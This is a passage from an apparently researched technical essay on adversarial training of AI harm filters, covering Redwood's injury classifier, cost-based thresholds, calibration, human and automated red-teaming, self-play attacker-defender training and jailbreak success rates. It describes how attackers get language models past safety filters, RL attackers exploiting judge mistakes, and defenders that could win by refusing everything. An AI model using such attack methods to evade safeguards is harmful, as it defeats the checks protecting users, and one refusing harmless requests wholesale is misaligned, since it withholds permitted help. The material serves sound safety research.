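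At that stage of the project, Redwood didn't count a missed injury as a failure if the generator had missed it too. The researchers wanted to study systems that do something bad on purpose, and a model can't intend a harm that it doesn't recognise. Shlegeris was unsure about this exclusion. He saw no obvious way to decide how often the generator's continuations must imply an injury to show that it understood. He also thought that a good filter might be one that blocks whatever it doesn't understand, in which case these misses would have to count as failures. The 2022 paper's definition of failure doesn't exempt them.

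In his reassessment, dmz preferred to change the task so that only vivid descriptions of injuries, which take competence to write, would count as failures. Under the original definition, Redwood could have improved its results just by using a bigger model, and would have learned little about models that misbehave deliberately. A model able to describe an injury vividly should also understand such descriptions well enough to learn to avoid them, though he said it remained to be seen whether this would work so neatly in practice.

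The narrower definition should also make borderline cases easier for labellers to agree on. Redwood's contractors drifted towards vague hints because those lay at the edge of its definition. If the edge instead falls among vivid descriptions, even borderline cases will be fairly blatant.

Defining failure to exclude accidental ones would suit a product poorly, though. A harmful output is just as bad for the reader if the model misunderstood it, so a deployed filter has to catch accidental failures too. The argument for excluding them applies to research that uses a small model to learn about a much more capable one.

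### The threshold from costs

Suppose the filter knew the probability $p$ that an output is harmful. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of blocking a harmless output and $C_{FN}$ the cost of releasing a harmful one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and releasing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p\,C_{FN}>(1-p)\,C_{FP}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

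*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule in a more general form that allows correct decisions to have costs too. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is $1/501$, or about 0.2%. The filter should then block an output that is 99.7% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank, which can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

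A developer can easily count the same loss twice. Elkan's example is a widely used set of German credit data that assigns a cost of 1 to turning down a good customer and 0 to turning down a bad one, although the bank ends up with the same cash either way. The 1 is supposed to be the profit the bank gives up. But the data also assign a cost of 0 to lending to the good customer, when they should show a gain measured from the same starting point. For a filter, the value of a harmless answer can count as a loss when the filter blocks it or as a gain when the filter releases it. Counting it in both places doubles the effective penalty for a false alarm and raises the filter's threshold in the example from 0.2% to 0.4%.

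Some misses can also do more harm than others, just as the bank loses more when a fraudulent payment is larger. Redwood's rule treated a bruise and a death alike, so the same threshold applied to both. A filter that scored different kinds of harm separately could use a lower threshold for the worse ones.

### Why the score is not a probability

The cost rule needs a probability, but a classifier's score usually isn't one. Scores are calibrated if they match how often outputs are harmful, so that about 0.2% of outputs scored 0.2% are harmful. Shlegeris called Redwood's 2021 classifier "extremely uncalibrated" because a score of 10% corresponded to a much lower chance of injury.

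Part of the reason may lie in the training data. A classifier learns how common harm is from the examples it sees, and developers usually give it far more harmful examples than it will meet in use. Elkan shows how to correct for this if nothing else has changed. Let $b$ be the share of harmful examples in training and $b'$ their share in use. If $s$ is the score, the corrected probability $p$ satisfies

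$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

For the 2022 classifiers, Redwood repeated injurious snippets until they were nearly as numerous as harmless ones, so $b$ was about 50%, while $b'$ was 2.4%. A score of 0.2% then corresponds to a true probability of about 0.005%. To block at a true probability of 0.2%, Redwood would have needed a score threshold of about 7.5%. It set its actual thresholds, between 0.17% and 0.21%, by testing how strict the filter could be before readers noticed a loss of quality, so they don't reflect a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the scores were true probabilities, these thresholds would imply that a miss is about 500 times as bad. With the correction, the implied ratio is closer to 20,000.

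The correction is only approximate here, because it assumes that the harmful and harmless examples in training each resemble their counterparts in use. But Redwood's training set contained a disproportionate number of fights and thousands of adversarial snippets.

Calibration breaks down under attack. The rewriting tool accepted only snippets that scored below 5%, yet labellers found an injury in 62% of those that Redwood used for training. The attackers had searched for injuries with low scores, so a low score on their snippets no longer indicated safety. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports the same weakness in language models used as filters, which tended to be overconfident and became significantly miscalibrated under adversarial conditions. Scores can be adjusted after training, but an adjustment fitted to ordinary traffic can't be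 relied on once an attacker is choosing the inputs.

Elkan points out that some classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank examples in roughly the right order. With such a classifier, developers can set the threshold for ordinary traffic by labeling a sample of outputs at various scores and finding the score at which the real rate of harm reaches 0.2%. At that rate, they would need about 5,000 labels near the threshold to find ten harmful outputs, so the labeling is expensive for a strict filter.

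A less attractive alternative is to rebalance the training set so that an ordinary cut-off of 50% has the same effect as a cut-off of 0.2% without rebalancing. By Elkan's formula, this would mean keeping only one harmless example in 500. Elkan also argues that such rebalancing has little effect on the standard learning methods he examined, though these didn't include neural networks.

### What a hard filter does to the outputs

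A stricter threshold changes what the generator's readers see, and one can calculate by how much. For a given prompt $x$, let $a(x)$ be the probability that the filter accepts a completion. The filtered distribution $g_t$ is the generator's distribution $g$ restricted to the accepted completions, so each of them becomes $1/a(x)$ times as likely as before. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is the average logarithm of that ratio over the filtered outputs:

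$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g_t\,\|\,g)=\sum_y g_t(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{g_t(y\mid x)}{g(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{1}{a(x)}=-\log a(x).$$

The ratio is the same for every accepted completion, so the sum reduces to a single term. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.29 if the filter accepts 75% of completions and 0.69 if it accepts 50%.

Of all the distributions that avoid the blocked completions, $g_t$ has the smallest divergence from $g$. Any other such distribution $r$ has a divergence from $g$ of $-\log a(x)$ plus its divergence from $g_t$, which is never negative. If a fraction $f$ of the raw completions has some other fault, such as being dull or ungrammatical, at most $f/a(x)$ of the filtered ones will have it. At 75% acceptance, any such fault can become at most a third more common, and at 50% it can at most double.

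The divergence depends only on how much the filter removes, so it is the same whether the filter blocks the worst quarter of the sentences or the best quarter. Someone still has to judge quality directly. While developing their classifiers, Ziegler and colleagues compared versions at a divergence of 0.5, which had not harmed quality in an early test. They then used direct quality estimates to set the final thresholds.

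A filter's average rejection rate depends on how many draws each prompt gets. Redwood's final classifiers rejected about 30% of random snippets, but 50% to 60% of the completions that the generator proposed during redrawing. These figures are compatible because difficult prompts need more draws. Suppose the filter accepts 80% of completions on nine prompts in ten and 10% on the tenth. If each prompt gets one draw, the filter rejects 27% of completions. If the system redraws until a completion is accepted, it needs 2.1 draws per prompt on average, and the filter rejects 53% of all draws. The average divergence is 0.43, and more than half of that comes from the one difficult prompt in ten.

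### Redrawing and refusing

How much a false positive rate matters depends on what the system does after a block. If the filter blocks 25% of harmless completions and the system redraws, a typical harmless prompt needs 1.33 draws on average, and five independent draws are all blocked about once in a thousand times. The reader gets a different sentence and probably never notices. If the system instead refuses after the first block, it refuses one harmless request in four.

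This also changes the threshold that the cost rule gives, because $C_{FP}$ depends on what follows a false alarm. Suppose a miss is 500 times as bad as a redraw, and a refusal is 20 times as bad as a redraw. The threshold is then 0.2% for a system that redraws and 3.8% for one that refuses, since a miss is only 25 times as bad as a refusal. A developer who copied a strict threshold from a story generator that redraws to a question-answering service that refuses would therefore block far too much.

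Redrawing works only if the generator can produce other acceptable outputs. Suppose a user asks a question with one right answer, the generator gives that answer 95% of the time, and the filter wrongly blocks it in every wording. Redrawing will eventually produce one of the remaining 5%, all of which are wrong. A refusal would be better, since the user would at least know to look elsewhere. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that their small loss of quality may be particular to their task. They thought it plausible that discarding half the candidates does little harm in most open-ended writing, provided that avoiding the catastrophe doesn't conflict with writing well, but they didn't expect every important task to be so easy.

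Even for stories, the researchers' quality test was mild. Shlegeris noted that fewer than 1% of random fan fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury, so a test on random prompts mostly measures cases where an injury is very easy to avoid. He suggested testing on passages where the original author had written an injury. The researchers also filtered only one sentence per story, and in a longer story the small changes from each sentence accumulate. If the filter accepts 75% of the candidates at each of 20 sentences, some stories become about 300 times as likely as they were without the filter.

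Developers can combine the two policies by redrawing a few times and then refusing. In the earlier sword-fight example, where 95% of raw completions are injurious, unlimited redrawing lets an injury through on about one request in 40. With a limit of five draws, the system refuses 82% of the time and lets an injury through on about one request in 230. On a prompt where the filter accepts 75% of completions, the same limit causes a refusal about once in a thousand requests. The limit therefore causes refusals almost entirely on dangerous prompts. If a request has one right answer and the filter wrongly blocks it, the system would also usually refuse, though the filter could still accept a wrong answer within the five draws.

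### When harm is rare

A service that refuses harmful requests needs a much lower false positive rate than Redwood's, because nearly all of its traffic is harmless. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful. A filter with a 0.1% false positive rate blocks about 1,000 of the harmless ones. Even if it also blocks all 100 harmful ones, only about 9% of the exchanges it blocks are harmful. That is much higher than the 0.01% rate among all exchanges, but most blocks are still mistakes.

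The filter is still worthwhile overall if a harm is more than ten times as bad as a needless refusal, because it prevents 100 harms and causes 1,000 needless refusals. But a block does not prove misconduct. If the service suspended every account that triggered the filter, it would suspend about ten innocent users for each guilty one (assuming one exchange per user). At Redwood's false positive rate of about 25%, the same service would refuse 250,000 harmless exchanges, and only one block in 2,500 would be correct.

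## Finding failures: human, assisted and automated adversaries

Once developers have defined the failure and set the threshold, they need an adversary to find forbidden outputs that score below it. The adversary may be a person typing into a web page or a language model trained for the job. Adversaries differ in how much access to the model they need, from its classifications alone to its internal weights. They also differ in who can correctly label the failures they find, which matters because mislabelled examples train the model to make mistakes. These failures should be diverse, because the model learns little more from many versions of one trick than from a single version. They should also resemble text that the system will encounter in use. Finally, they should be severe, though blatant failures are usually harder to find than borderline ones.

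| Adversary | Access needed | Source of labels | Diversity | Realism | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | Verdicts or scores | Other people | Good until writers settle on a trick | High | Follows instructions and pay |
| People with search tools | Scores, sometimes gradients | Other people | Limited by the starting texts | Mixed, since word swaps make odd prose | High in skilled hands |
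| Automatic paraphrase | Scores | Other people, for each paraphrase | Low | High | At best that of the originals |
| Gradient-guided search | Weights | The original's label, if the meaning survives | Depends on the starting texts | Often unreadable | Follows the search target |
| Prompted language models | Outputs | A second model or people | High | High | Rarely measured |
| Attackers trained by reinforcement learning | Outputs and a reward | Usually a second model | Low unless something prevents collapse | Fair, with a penalty for odd text | Follows the judge |

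### People writing attacks

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, crowdworkers attacked a classifier of offensive messages over three rounds, each of which produced 1,000 examples. Workers could earn up to five points, one for each message they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe, and they had two tries at each point. From the second round on, the message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. The average score fell from 4.56 points to 2.56 and then to 1.6. When workers then wrote replies within a conversation, the average rose to 2.89, because three rounds of single messages had not prepared the classifier for replies that are cruel only in context.

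The researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier, and trained a second series of classifiers on those. They compared the two series by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that were offensive. On the adversarial test messages, the classifier trained on attacks scored 67.6 and the one trained on ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. On the Wikipedia comments that the original classifier had learned from, the original scored 83.3, the classifier with extra ordinary messages 82.1 and the one trained on attacks 78.0. The classifier trained on attacks caught more of the offensive comments than the original, but it flagged more harmless ones.

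In that study, the person who wrote an attack also decided that it was offensive. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, checked the labels more carefully. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and a sentence and decides whether the passage makes the sentence definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A writer received a passage and a target answer, and had to write a sentence that fit the answer but that the model misclassified. Two other people then checked each apparent error, and a third decided when they disagreed.

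Over three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of the sentences, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 9.52%, about half as many. The confirmed share of apparent errors fell as the models improved, from 62% in the first round to 49% in the other two. When Nie and colleagues compared equal amounts of training data, the confirmed errors were much more useful than unchecked examples. In later rounds, training on the unchecked examples left the model at chance level. Adding the whole collection to the ordinary training data did not reduce performance on the ordinary tests, in contrast to the result with offensive messages.

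The writers in *Adversarial NLI* took three to six minutes on average to produce each confirmed error, while Redwood's unaided contractors took 20 minutes or more. Ziegler and colleagues note that most earlier researchers chose tasks where unaided people could easily find failures. This stopped being true of the injury task after some adversarial training, so they built the rewriting tool. Contractors also told them the work was much more frustrating without it.

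### Altering existing text automatically

A language model can paraphrase attacks that people have written. This requires only the filter's scores and can produce any amount of fluent text. However, a paraphrase keeps the idea of the original, so it adds new names and settings but few new kinds of failure. It can also lose the forbidden property, as most of Redwood's GPT-3 paraphrases did, so people still have to read every one.

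Gradient-guided search needs much more access to the model. A program chooses replacement words using the same kind of gradient that Redwood's tool used to highlight influential words. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) classes such methods as white-box attacks, which use the model's internals, unlike black-box attacks. Developers have the weights of their own models, so access is not an obstacle for them.

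Gradient-based searches have more trouble with realism, since following the gradient alone does nothing to keep the text readable. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) avoided them in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* because they can produce nonsensical strings, and the team wanted failures that users might actually encounter. That is a good reason if the system will only have ordinary users, who won't type such strings, but a determined attacker will if they work. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) also restrict themselves to natural language in *Safety Alignment of Language Models via Non-cooperative Games*, arguing that a separate filter can catch text to which a language model assigns very low probability.

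Search can also be too slow for training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some earlier attempts to optimise prompts inside a training loop took hours per attack. Redwood's tool avoided both problems by having a person choose the replacement.

### Language models as attackers

Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, replaced the human writers with a language model. They used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot built on the same model. A one-line prompt made Gopher list questions to ask someone, and the chatbot answered half a million of them. A smaller classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

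The researchers then tried to raise this yield. One method added earlier questions to the attacker's prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive answers. It picked each question with probability proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$, where $r$ was the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer was offensive. A question with $r=0.9$ was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with $r=0.1$. This produced more offensive answers, and the questions stayed about as varied as before. Training the attacker on the successful questions raised the yield by a similar amount but made the questions less varied.

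Reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacker for each offensive answer it elicits, was the most successful method. The best version drew an offensive answer more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. The attacker had converged on one line of questioning, even though the training penalized KL divergence from its starting point to discourage this. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

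People and models also found different failures. The human adversaries' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the simple prompt and at most 19% for reinforcement learning. Offensive answers to innocent questions are arguably more worrying, since an ordinary user could run into them. Perez and colleagues recommended the automated method as a complement to human testing.

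### The labelling problem

All of these percentages depend on the classifier that labeled the answers. Perez and colleagues could use a classifier because they were attacking a chatbot. When the classifier itself is the target, its output can't show whether an attack succeeded.

Suppose an attacker earns a reward whenever the filter gives a low score to a text that is supposed to contain an injury. It can earn the reward by describing an injury that the filter doesn't recognise, or by leaving the injury out. Leaving it out is much easier, and then the filter's low score is correct. Suppose half of the attacker's texts really contain an injury, the filter misses 1% of those, and it passes 75% of the harmless ones. The share of real failures among the texts that pass is

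$$\frac{0.5\times 0.01}{0.5\times 0.01+0.5\times 0.75}\approx 1.3\%,$$

or about one in 76. If the filter improves until it misses only 0.1% of injuries, the share falls to about one in 750. The better the filter gets, the more of the attacker's apparent successes are texts that the filter judged correctly. Developers who trained on all of them as injuries would mostly be teaching the filter to block harmless text.

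Some forbidden properties are simple enough for a program to check. Perez and colleagues give the example of a function that looks for a social security number in the output. For most others, the label has to come from a person or a second model. Using a model raises Ziegler's objection again, that a model able to label reliably should itself be the filter.

The objection is weaker when the judge has an advantage that the filter can't have. The judge may be too slow or expensive to run on every output in deployment. It may also have more information, such as the request the attacker started from. Without such an advantage, rewarding disagreement between the two models rewards the mistakes of both, which is how Redwood's language-model adversary collected so many harmless sentences.

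Paulus and colleagues add that a judge's numerical scores are hard to verify without ground truth and mean different things in different contexts. They therefore have the judge pick the better of two candidates, which language models do more reliably than they assign scores. This makes the verdicts steadier, though a judge that consistently misreads figurative language will still misread it when comparing pairs.

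### A reward for an automated attacker

A reward for an attacker on the injury filter might combine three quantities. Let $a$ be a prompt and completion that the attacker proposes. Let $v(a)$ be 1 if a trustworthy check confirms an injury and 0 if it doesn't. Let $n(a)$ measure novelty, from 0 for a copy of an earlier attack to 1 for something entirely new. With $c(a)$ for the filter's score and $t$ for its threshold, let

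$$s(a)=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\ln c(a)}{\ln t}\right\}.$$

This equals 1 for any text that the filter would release and approaches 0 as the filter becomes certain of an injury. In between it gives partial credit, so that the attacker can tell when it is getting closer. One possible reward is

$$R(a)=v(a)\,\big[s(a)+\lambda\,n(a)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much novelty counts. The following table uses $\lambda=0.5$, a threshold of 0.2% and invented candidates. Each of the last three columns leaves out one of the quantities.

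| Candidate | $v$ | Filter score | $n$ | Full reward | Without $v$ | Without $s$ | Without $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury hidden in a new way | 1 | 0.1% | 0.8 | **1.40** | 1.40 | 0.40 | **1.00** |
| Injury hidden by a familiar trick | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 | **1.00** |
| Harmless sentence | 0 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0 | **1.45** | 0 | 0 |
| Obvious injury, which the filter blocks | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | **0.45** | 0.02 |

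Without the check, the harmless sentence gets the highest reward, and it is also the easiest to write. Without the filter score, the attacker gets the most reward for injuries that the filter already blocks, so it produces gory text that is of little use for training the filter. Without the novelty reward, a familiar trick is rewarded as much as a new one, and training will reinforce the familiar trick because it already works. This happened to the attacker that put the same word in 78% of its questions.

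Because $s(a)$ is capped, the attacker gains nothing by pushing the score further below the threshold. Redwood's contractors also had a fixed target, a score below 5%, but their examples still tended to be borderline. Capping a reward also doesn't always keep a model from overdoing the rewarded behavior. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a single model to explore harmful interpretations of a request in its reasoning and then give a safe answer. They capped the reward for harmful reasoning, but when they applied the combined reward to the whole output, the reasoning kept getting more harmful, well beyond what the exercise required. It also became more harmful on innocent requests, and the answers to those became less helpful. They found they had to reward the reasoning and the answer separately.

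The formula leaves out severity and realism. If $v(a)$ rated how serious the injury is instead of giving a yes or no, a vivid death would score higher than a hint of a bruise. For realism, researchers usually subtract a KL penalty, as Perez and colleagues did, to keep the attacker's text close to an ordinary language model's.

The check is harder to supply. Reinforcement learning can require hundreds of thousands of verdicts, far more than people can give, so in practice a model provides $v(a)$. The attacker then learns to exploit that model's mistakes as well as the filter's. People can at least read a random sample of the rewarded attacks to estimate what fraction are genuine.

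### What attackers are paid for

People respond to their rewards too. Suppose contractors receive a fixed bonus for each attack that checkers confirm. A borderline injury takes ten minutes to write and has a 60% chance of confirmation, while a blatant one takes 40 minutes and has a 95% chance. Writing borderline cases then earns an average of 3.6 bonuses an hour, and writing blatant ones earns 1.4. For blatant cases to earn contractors as much per hour, the developers would have to pay over two and a half times as much for each confirmed one. And if a contractor finds a trick that takes only two minutes to reuse, repeating it will earn more than either.

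Researchers have tried several remedies. Nie and colleagues paid a bonus only if other people confirmed the error, and raised the pay as the rounds became harder. In later rounds, they tested each attempt against a model drawn at random from several, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single one. They also added new passages, eventually from news, fiction and court transcripts. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* gave workers points with no cash value and, half of the time, assigned them one of 1,365 topics, such as bowling or Gouda cheese.

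Even varied attacks can share their writers' habits, which a model may learn instead of the task. To test for this, Nie and colleagues kept some writers' sentences out of the training data. One of their best models answered 53.7% of the whole test set correctly, and 49.7% of the part those writers wrote. They considered the difference negligible, and it suggests that most of what the model learned did not depend on knowing a writer's style.

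### Training attacker and defender together

Redwood's dmz had concluded that frequent retraining would stop contractors from reusing their tricks. Liu and colleagues automated this by training an attacker and a defender at the same time, using one language model for both. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it so that a harmful one looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier, WildGuard, then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

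The attacker wins by obtaining a harmful answer or by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping a harmful request harmful, or a harmless one harmless, when it rewrites it. This partly addresses the labelling problem because the original request comes with a label.

Liu and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about an idealised version of the game. Let $r(x,y)$ be the judge's rating of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, which is negative if the answer is unsafe. The attacker tries to minimise the rating and the defender tries to maximise it. The theorem assumes that a refusal is rated exactly 0. Since the defender can always refuse, its average rating $V$ at equilibrium is at least 0. If a prompt pushed the rating below $V$, the attacker would switch to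 it, so no such prompt exists. The defender's rating is therefore at least 0 on every prompt, including those the attacker never uses.

In the theorem, an answer counts as safe if the judge rates it safe, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. It also holds only at equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

The clearest benefit in their experiments was more diverse attacks. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic out of 35 known ones. Its rewritten requests stayed harmful or harmless like the originals only about 60% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had ignored the originals, which were an even mix. With a defender that kept learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks. Once the defender learns to resist a tactic, that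 tactic stops earning rewards, so training pushes the attacker toward others.

The defenders improved as well. One of the five models, Qwen2.5-14B, originally gave harmful answers to 74.2% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public collection that also supplied the plain requests the attacker rewrote. Training on a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and self-play reduced it to 37.2%, both with extra training on ordinary conversation. Self-play without the extra training reduced it further, to 27.2%, but the model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Self-play with the extra training gave a win rate of 38.1%.

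WildGuard supplied the rewards and also scored some of the tests, so the model might have learned to score well with WildGuard in particular. Liu and colleagues therefore tested it with other judges and automated attackers. An attack that refines a single prompt succeeded 21.8% of the time before self-play and 10.8% after. A stronger attack that plans over a whole conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-play had used single exchanges, and as with the human attackers of 2019, a longer conversation gave the attacker new ways to succeed.

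Researchers disagree about whether one model should be both attacker and defender. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) favours this approach because a model that attacks itself can discover its own weaknesses. Paulus and colleagues train two separate models, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is therefore unsafe as a defender. The attacker may also inherit the defender's caution. The safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 refused to write attacks in their experiments and in those of Liu and colleagues. Paulus and colleagues replaced it with a version that had its refusals removed.

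They also object to making the attacker's reward the exact opposite of the defender's. Under such a reward, the attacker can win just by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. In their version, the attacker tries to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse, and earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. An attack that changes the meaning of the original request always loses to one that preserves it.

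*MAGIC* (2026) also has an attacker and a defender evolve together. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) applies self-play to attackers that split a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. On two sets of harmful prompts from outside the training data, its defender reduced the attack success rate by 68.3% and 52.6%. But the tests used the attacker as it was before training, so they don't show how well the defender would resist the stronger attacker that self-play produced.

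## Training on the examples that the adversary finds

After people label the examples that the adversary finds, developers train the filter on them. The result depends on seemingly minor choices, such as how often each example appears in the training data and whether the data also include harmless text that resembles the attacks.

### The retraining loop

Let $D$ be the labelled ordinary examples and $A$ an archive of labelled adversarial examples, which is empty at first.

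1. Train a first filter on $D$ and set its threshold on ordinary text kept out of training.
2. Let the adversary attack the current filter until it has produced $n$ new examples. *Choice: a smaller $n$ gives the adversary a new target more often.*
3. Label the new examples. Hold some back for validation and add the rest to $A$, including those that turn out to be harmless.
4. Add harmless examples in the style of the attacks to $A$. *Choice: how many.*
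5. Mix a training set from $D$ and $A$. *Choices: what share of each batch is adversarial, how often to repeat each example, and which old attacks to replay.*
6. Pick the starting weights. *Choice: the original language model or the last filter.*
7. Train, and keep the version that makes the fewest errors on the validation examples.
8. Set the threshold again, because the new mixture will have shifted the scores.
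9. Test the filter on a kind of attack that $A$ does not contain, then return to step 2.

Restarting from the original model takes more computing, but it gives old and new examples an equal chance to shape the filter. Continuing from the last filter is faster, but a model that trains only on the newest attacks may forget the older ones, so developers include those too. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had people attack a model for 20 rounds, and after each round they continued training it on everything collected so far. Redwood also kept every old attack but trained a new classifier each time. Image researchers don't need to store old attacks, because they can compute new ones for every batch.

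| Choice | Ziegler and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Original language model | Last round's model | Training never restarts |
| New target | Each round, and once during each of the two rounds of human attacks | Every 550 examples | Every batch |
| Adversarial share | 11% by the last round | All of the new data | All of each batch |
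| Old attacks | All | All | None |

At Wallace and colleagues' pace, Redwood's contractors would have faced about nine successive targets while writing the tool-assisted examples, instead of two.

### How much 1,000 new examples count

Suppose the adversary finds 1,000 injuries that the filter missed, and the developers add them to 166,000 ordinary examples. The new examples make up $1{,}000/167{,}000$, or 0.6%, of the training set. If each appears five times, their share rises to $5{,}000/171{,}000$, or 2.9%. With batches of 32, one of these examples appears about once every five batches without the repetition and about once per batch with it.

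To give $n$ new examples a share $s$ alongside $N$ ordinary ones, the developers must repeat each of them

$$k=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{N}{n}$$

times. A 10% share takes 18 copies of each example and a 50% share takes 166, by which point the filter could simply memorise them.

Repeating every injurious example, ordinary or adversarial, has less effect. If a tenth of the ordinary examples are injurious, the 1,000 new adversarial examples make up 5.7% of all injurious examples. Showing each one five times doesn't change that share, so the filter still learns what an injury looks like almost entirely from ordinary text.

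These shares understate the influence of the new examples, because training responds most to errors. The usual loss on an injury that the filter scores at $c$ is $-\ln c$, which is 6.2 for a score of 0.2%. If the ordinary examples have an average loss of 0.05, the 1,000 new ones account for 43% of the total loss when training starts. This may partly explain why extra repetition had almost no effect when Ziegler and colleagues tried it, even though a single example could then appear up to 25 times. The extra copies also added no new information.

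### Twenty rounds of human attacks

More rounds do bring new information. Wallace and colleagues used a version of natural language inference in which the model decides whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. They used only ten paragraphs so that the model would improve quickly. One group of workers wrote sentences without seeing a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers updated after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences. Researchers wrote the test sentences without trying to fool any model.

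After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on attacks kept improving. After 20 rounds, training on attacks against the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary sentences, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. Training on attacks against the fixed model gave an accuracy between the two. People scored 93.2%.

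Each attack cost about twice as much as an ordinary sentence. But adding more ordinary sentences was no longer helping much by then, so doubling their number would probably not have closed the gap. The ordinary sentences also contained more accidental clues to the answer. A model that saw only the sentence, without the paragraph, guessed correctly on 75.4% of the ordinary data and 69.7% of the attacks against the updated model.

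The improvement did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two other test sets for the same task, all three final models did about as well as the model they started from. Wallace and colleagues collected nearly 700 checked attacks per paragraph, while Redwood's 18,910 adversarial snippets had to cover all of fan fiction. Redwood also stopped after three rounds, so its experiment is weak evidence of what 20 rounds would have done.

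### Projected gradient descent

For images, a program can run the attack inside the training process. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues used to approximate the inner maximisation in their objective:

1. Start with a random alteration $\delta$ from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$.
2. Compute how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.
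3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps ten times.
6. Train the model on the altered image with its original label.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{u}L(\theta,u+\delta,z)\big),$$

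where $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the limit is 8 and each step is 2. If the loss keeps rising with brightness, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps (starting from no alteration) and stays there. The fast attack of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

Step 6 treats $\delta$ as fixed, although the worst alteration changes as the model changes. This is valid if the search has reached the maximum, because a slight shift in the best $\delta$ then has no first-order effect on the loss. If the search stops before the maximum, the model trains against a weaker attack than the objective specifies.

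A ten-step attack needs about ten extra forward and backward passes through the network, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation. Mądry and colleagues' best model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. The figure for handwritten digits was over 89%.

Training for longer can undo part of the gain. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and tracked the error rate on attacked test images. It fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the error on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Longer training rarely raises test error in ordinary deep learning, so researchers usually train for as long as they can.

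Stopping early worked at least as well as any other single remedy that Rice and colleagues tried, and it accounted for most of the apparent progress since 2017. TRADES, a newer method, had a reported error of 43.4%, but this rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. The original method matched that reported error when stopped at the right time. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test images, which makes the best figures slightly too favourable. Developers should choose it using separate validation attacks, as in step 7 of the retraining loop.

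*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, a large enough network can fit its training attacks almost perfectly and still do well on new ones, although some gap in performance between the two is unavoidable. The proof shows that such networks exist, but training may not find one.

### Perturbing word embeddings

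A program searching for adversarial text has to replace whole words because it can't change a word slightly, as it could a pixel. Trying the combinations is slow. R2D2, an early method for language models, searches for a string of text that makes the model comply with a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse. One complete search takes about 2,570 passes through the model.

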